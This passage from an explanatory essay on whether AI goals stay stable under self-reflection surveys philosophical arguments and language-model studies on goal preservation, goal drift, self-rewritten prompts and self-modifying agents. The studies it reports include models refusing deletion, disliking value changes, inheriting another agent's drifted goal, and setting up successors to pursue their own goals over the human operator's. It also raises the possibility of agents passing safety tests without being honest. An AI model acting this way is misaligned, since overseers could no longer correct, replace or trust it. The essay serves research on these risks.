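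Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to arrange to lack the means to one's goal later, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, since by the time the wall goes unpainted, Marian has no goal that she is failing to achieve. The critic answered that an agent is irrational if she does not take a necessary means, whether or not she later counts as having failed.

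Much of the disagreement is about what a goal is. Southan defines it as an end that the agent intends to bring about. The critics mean a standard by which an agent scores the whole future. The well-behaved agent of Everitt and colleagues, for example, scores the future by its present utility function. An agent with such a standard has a reason to keep it. Southan replied that the paper claims only that dropping a goal would not be instrumentally irrational. It is not about any particular utility function, Southan said, and doesn't predict what agents will do. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons, for instance because it resembles people or today's AIs.

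Other philosophers have found the general argument weaker than its supporters suppose, without rejecting all of it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to show that rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to be biased towards preserving those desires. A bias is weaker than a requirement, so this result is compatible with the narrow claim that Southan and colleagues make. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites both papers as pushback, and argues that the usefulness of self-preservation as a goal does not imply a catastrophic difficulty in shutting AI down without substantial further assumptions.

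Even if Southan and colleagues are right, Benson-Tilsen's argument would survive, because it doesn't depend on a duty to keep one's goals. An agent that holds its goals loosely will probably drop them at some point in a long series of revisions. If it ever adopts a goal that it does protect, it will tend to keep that one. Loosely held goals would therefore delay stability, and could prevent it if the agent never adopts a goal that it protects. They would also make the final values harder to predict, since the goal that lasts may have little to do with the one that training produced, even if engineers had managed to instil a good one.

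### Leaving the problem to a smarter AI

Some people who find shard theory's picture of values convincing accept that reflective stability is a real problem but see no need to solve it now. They argue that if we can build an AI that is smarter than we are and shares our aims, it can solve the problem for us. This argument has some force, because such an AI would have the same advantages as Turner's diamond agent in protecting its values. It would also know what kind of system it was dealing with, whereas the researchers of 2013 had to guess.

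The difficulty is that the AI has to stay aligned while it does the work, and Benson-Tilsen argues that hard new problems of this sort make a mind revise itself. Until it finishes, its alignment would be unreflective, meaning that its good behaviour was not designed to survive an examination of its own values. If those values were slightly wrong, a solution could make matters worse, because the AI would then know how to make the errors permanent. The plan is much safer if people can still correct the AI while it works, but that depends on corrigibility, which the AI may well lose before it finishes.

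The plan's success therefore depends heavily on how long this period lasts. It could succeed if a system can do most of the research before its own values come under serious pressure, but it probably won't if the pressure begins as soon as the system is capable enough to be useful. We can't tell from Benson-Tilsen's argument which of these to expect, because it doesn't specify how quickly the pressure builds.

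Leaving the problem for later is also not a reason to stop working on it today. When MIRI parted with its team, one commenter argued that people should have this kind of theory ready in case AI becomes able to help with the research. Another made the same argument about the plan Soares and Yudkowsky favour, in which smarter humans take over the work, because those humans would also want as much of it as possible to be done already.

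## What have tests on language models shown?

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, investigated whether an AI would begin to question its own values before it had done much of the research that people hope to leave to it. Existing training methods had made language models behave fairly well without aiming for reflective stability, and the theoretical debate over whether their good behavior would last had stalled. The researchers therefore described one way a more capable model might undo its own alignment, and looked for early signs of it in the OpenAI models of the time.

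### Why a good planner might question its own goals

Lucassen and colleagues describe an agent's plans as a stack, with the broadest aim at the top and the current task at the bottom. For example, an AI might want to help the company it works for, so it tries to fix a bug in the payment software. To do that it decides to test the database, and to test the database it reads a log. If the log shows that the program crashes before it reaches the database, the AI should drop the last two tasks and reconsider the bug. They call this stepping back, and expect any AI that can do long research projects to be good at it.

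Under the Counterfactual Priority Change (CPC) criterion, an agent should reconsider its plan exactly when rebuilding it from some point in the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Reconsidering earlier wastes time working out the same plan again, while waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent will abandon.

The criterion applies at every level, including the AI's top-level aim. Suppose the AI helps the company out of a trained habit, which it would give up if it compared the habit with the other things it values. Giving up the habit would change what the AI does next, so an AI that fully follows the criterion will reconsider the habit and stop helping. An AI whose alignment is reflectively stable can follow the same criterion safely, because it would examine its top-level aim and keep it. The danger therefore arises only if the AI steps back whenever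 the criterion is met and has values that it would change if it examined them.

No real agent could follow the criterion exactly, since it would have to rebuild its whole plan before every action, but Lucassen and colleagues expect more capable agents to come closer. People are a partial counterexample, because they drop a failing proof within minutes but may spend years in an unsuitable career without asking why. However, people mostly reconsider their plans after a failure, and careers seldom fail outright. An AI doing hard research would fail often, so it would have more occasions to question its higher-level aims. Engineers could try to train it to reconsider only its lower-level plans, and accept that it will sometimes get stuck on a bad idea until someone restarts it.

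### Equations, levers and cards

The first experiment tested whether models step back when they should under the criterion. Lucassen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by factoring, and to switch to the quadratic formula only if factoring failed. They meant to use equations that do not factor, to force a switch. They then cut off each written solution at many points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would say yes when it was about to switch and no at all other times. GPT-4 said yes noticeably more often shortly before the switch, but GPT-3.5 did not.

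This is weak evidence. Several wordings of the question passed the team's checks but produced quite different answers, and the team picked one arbitrarily. Both equations printed as samples do factor, since 5x² − 50x + 125 is 5(x − 5)² and 2x² − 32x + 78 is 2(x − 3)(x − 13). GPT-3.5 had already found both of the second equation's roots when it recommended trying something else. So at least some of the switches were unnecessary and don't show a model abandoning a failed method.

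In the second experiment, the models chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. The payouts varied randomly around these averages, so a model had to notice when a lever that had looked good was not the best. GPT-3.5 did worst, but none of the three GPT-4 versions consistently beat the others, and no model reliably settled on the best lever. The team found no clear trend with scale.

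The third experiment tested for unstable preferences. The team took sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked the models which card they preferred in every pair. A model might prefer Market to Smithy, Smithy to Village, and Village to Market. Such a cycle is a weakness because a trader could charge the model a small fee for each swap and lead it back to the card it started with. The team pointed out each cycle and asked whether the model wanted to remove it. Over 50 random card sets and six wordings of the question, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5 sometimes kept them.

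Fewer cycles mean GPT-4 has less to change if it reflects, but its readiness to remove them makes it more likely to change whatever is left. Lucassen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret the smaller number of cycles. Models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, although theorists have not managed to describe one. Or they may be moving towards resisting correction, which would become common only once almost all the inconsistencies were gone.

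The cards are also a weak test of values, because a player wants them only in order to win, so removing a cycle mostly corrects a mistake about how useful they are. Wanting to be consistent also doesn't determine which card the model ends up ranking first. Reversing any one of its three choices removes the cycle of Market, Smithy and Village, and each reversal leaves a different card on top. Newer models replaced both of the tested ones long ago, so the experiments are now mainly useful as a design that others could repeat.

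### Do larger models have more coherent values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a similar question about a much wider range of preferences. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every event x has an average score μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose x over y with probability

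P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts the choices, the more coherent the preferences are. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models accept changes to their values. They took pairs of events where a model preferred one to the other, described a future in which it had the opposite preference, and asked how it rated that future. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences, as the goal-preservation argument predicts. But Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show models actively resisting changes. It may not even show that models are reluctant to accept correction,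 because a model that prefers peace to war ought to dislike a future in which it prefers war, as most people would.

The models had some values that no developer is likely to have chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The larger the models, the more similar their utilities were, perhaps because they learn from much the same data. If so, the values a model ends up with are not arbitrary, though they may still be bad.

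Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are so coherent. They took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, ranging from the weakest to the strongest form of whatever made it attractive. A model that prefers the original to some alternative should like a stronger version at least as well, so they counted the comparisons in which the model's rate of choosing the statement never fell as the statement got stronger. The full-sized GPT-5.4 passed in only 41.3 per cent of comparisons when it answered at once and 58.6 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, but the results still suggest that coherence doesn't simply come with size and that time to reason may matter more. If so, a model's preferences may become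 more coherent during a single task, without further training.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the coherent choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have written better. They also took the sponsor's offer into account, since they wrote worse when the outcome was plainly harmful. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*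 (2026) similarly reports that models' choices between actions with uncertain results predict their behaviour much better than their stated preferences do.

If a ranking does not motivate a model to write a better essay, it is unlikely to motivate the model to protect its values. Yet some models have acted to keep their values when told they would be retrained.

### Losing a goal without deciding to

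A model can also lose a goal without deciding to give it up. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured how far agents strayed from their instructions during long tasks. All the agents strayed more when they had to adapt over a long time and something in the task pushed them towards another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed an imaginary fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged it to invest in companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models kept maximising profit almost perfectly over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and showed them its record. Several carried on as GPT-4o-mini had, including some that recognised the right goal. Only GPT-5.1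 recovered consistently across versions of the test.

In another version, Menon and colleagues changed the models' orders after 15 steps, from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it could reason first. The models were probably following the pattern of their own earlier actions, as others had followed GPT-4o-mini's, rather than trying to preserve a goal. The weights stayed fixed and the goals came from written orders, so these tests don't show whether a model would endorse the values it got from training. They are relevant to handing research over to AI, because one AI may continue another's work for weeks and inherit its mistakes.

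### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The models could test each draft in trial conversations and stop whenever they saw nothing left to improve. Stroganov gave them no goal in some of the 54 runs, asked them to make themselves happier in others, and asked them to make themselves better in the rest.

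A model that stops revising its prompt has reached one it would keep, so the prompt is reflectively stable in this narrow sense. When this happened depended more on the model than on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped within ten revisions in every run. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and was still making changes after 101 revisions in a run that Stroganov extended. Most of those revisions swapped one set of adjectives for another. Stroganov also compared GPT-4o's answers before and after each of 20 revisions, and a blind judge could not reliably tell which answers were better for any of the revisions.

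Gemini 3 Pro returned to the same few characters every four or five revisions. In one run it named itself the Weaver, then changed to the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry cannot grow, and then to the Resonator on the grounds that gardening was a burden. An agent can therefore revise itself indefinitely without settling, at least when nothing outside it tests whether the changes help.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first draft. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped its wording for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. The prompts record only what the models wrote about themselves, and Stroganov did not measure whether their behaviour stayed honest. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any prompt, each model's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to those of the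 other models. The stability may therefore come mostly from the network that kept writing the prompts, whose weights did not change. If so, it is little evidence of what would happen if a model could change its weights.

### Choosing a successor

What an agent tries to preserve also depends on what it regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained copies of five models to say that "I" means their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Although the training texts stated no wishes, models that identified with their preferences rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that identified with their weights usually refused to be deleted, but they agreed to be shut down 74 per cent of the time when an identical copy would keep running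 elsewhere.

Hao and Ho then asked the models to configure a more capable successor, which would replace them. The original models chose to make it follow the human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that identified with their goal did so 46 per cent of the time, and chose to train the successor as their own continuation 44 per cent of the time. For models that identified with their preferences, the figures were 41 and 43 per cent. In a separate question that offered no choice about whom the successor would obey, even the original models chose to pass on their own preferences 98 per cent of the time. A model can therefore want to pass on its preferences and still defer to people, but fairly ordinary statements about what it is can make it defer much less often. These were single multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and no model had the tools to build anything.

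### Self-improvement without proofs

Existing systems that modify themselves are far from the theoretical ideal, the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines*. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the proofs because nobody can find them for most changes to a real AI system. Their system starts with one coding agent, which proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it runs and can still edit code. It then picks an agent from the archive to modify next, favouring those that scored well and have produced few new versions.

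After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could not have developed this way, because it makes only changes it has proved to be improvements. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but the agents could change only their tools and ways of working. The language model inside them and the rules for choosing which agents to keep stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version in which the agents can also change the procedure that proposes and makes the modifications.

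Training a model on data it generated changes its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), every model tested this way became less safe, and the damage built up with each round. *SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing agents before and after does not prove that the self-improvement caused the failures. A decline over many rounds is less likely to be chance, but it still doesn't show which change caused the harm. In any case, safety declined as a side effect of updates that improved something else, not because the models examined their safety training and rejected it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore recommends checking safety separately from ability after each update.

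In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the ability to edit code lasts because the system discards every agent that loses it. Honesty and obedience have no such protection unless engineers also test for them, and an agent might learn to pass such a test without being honest or obedient. Zhang and colleagues suggest a safeguard that the agents cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system. This would not make the agents' values reflectively stable, because the safeguard would stay in place whether or not the agents would choose to keep it.
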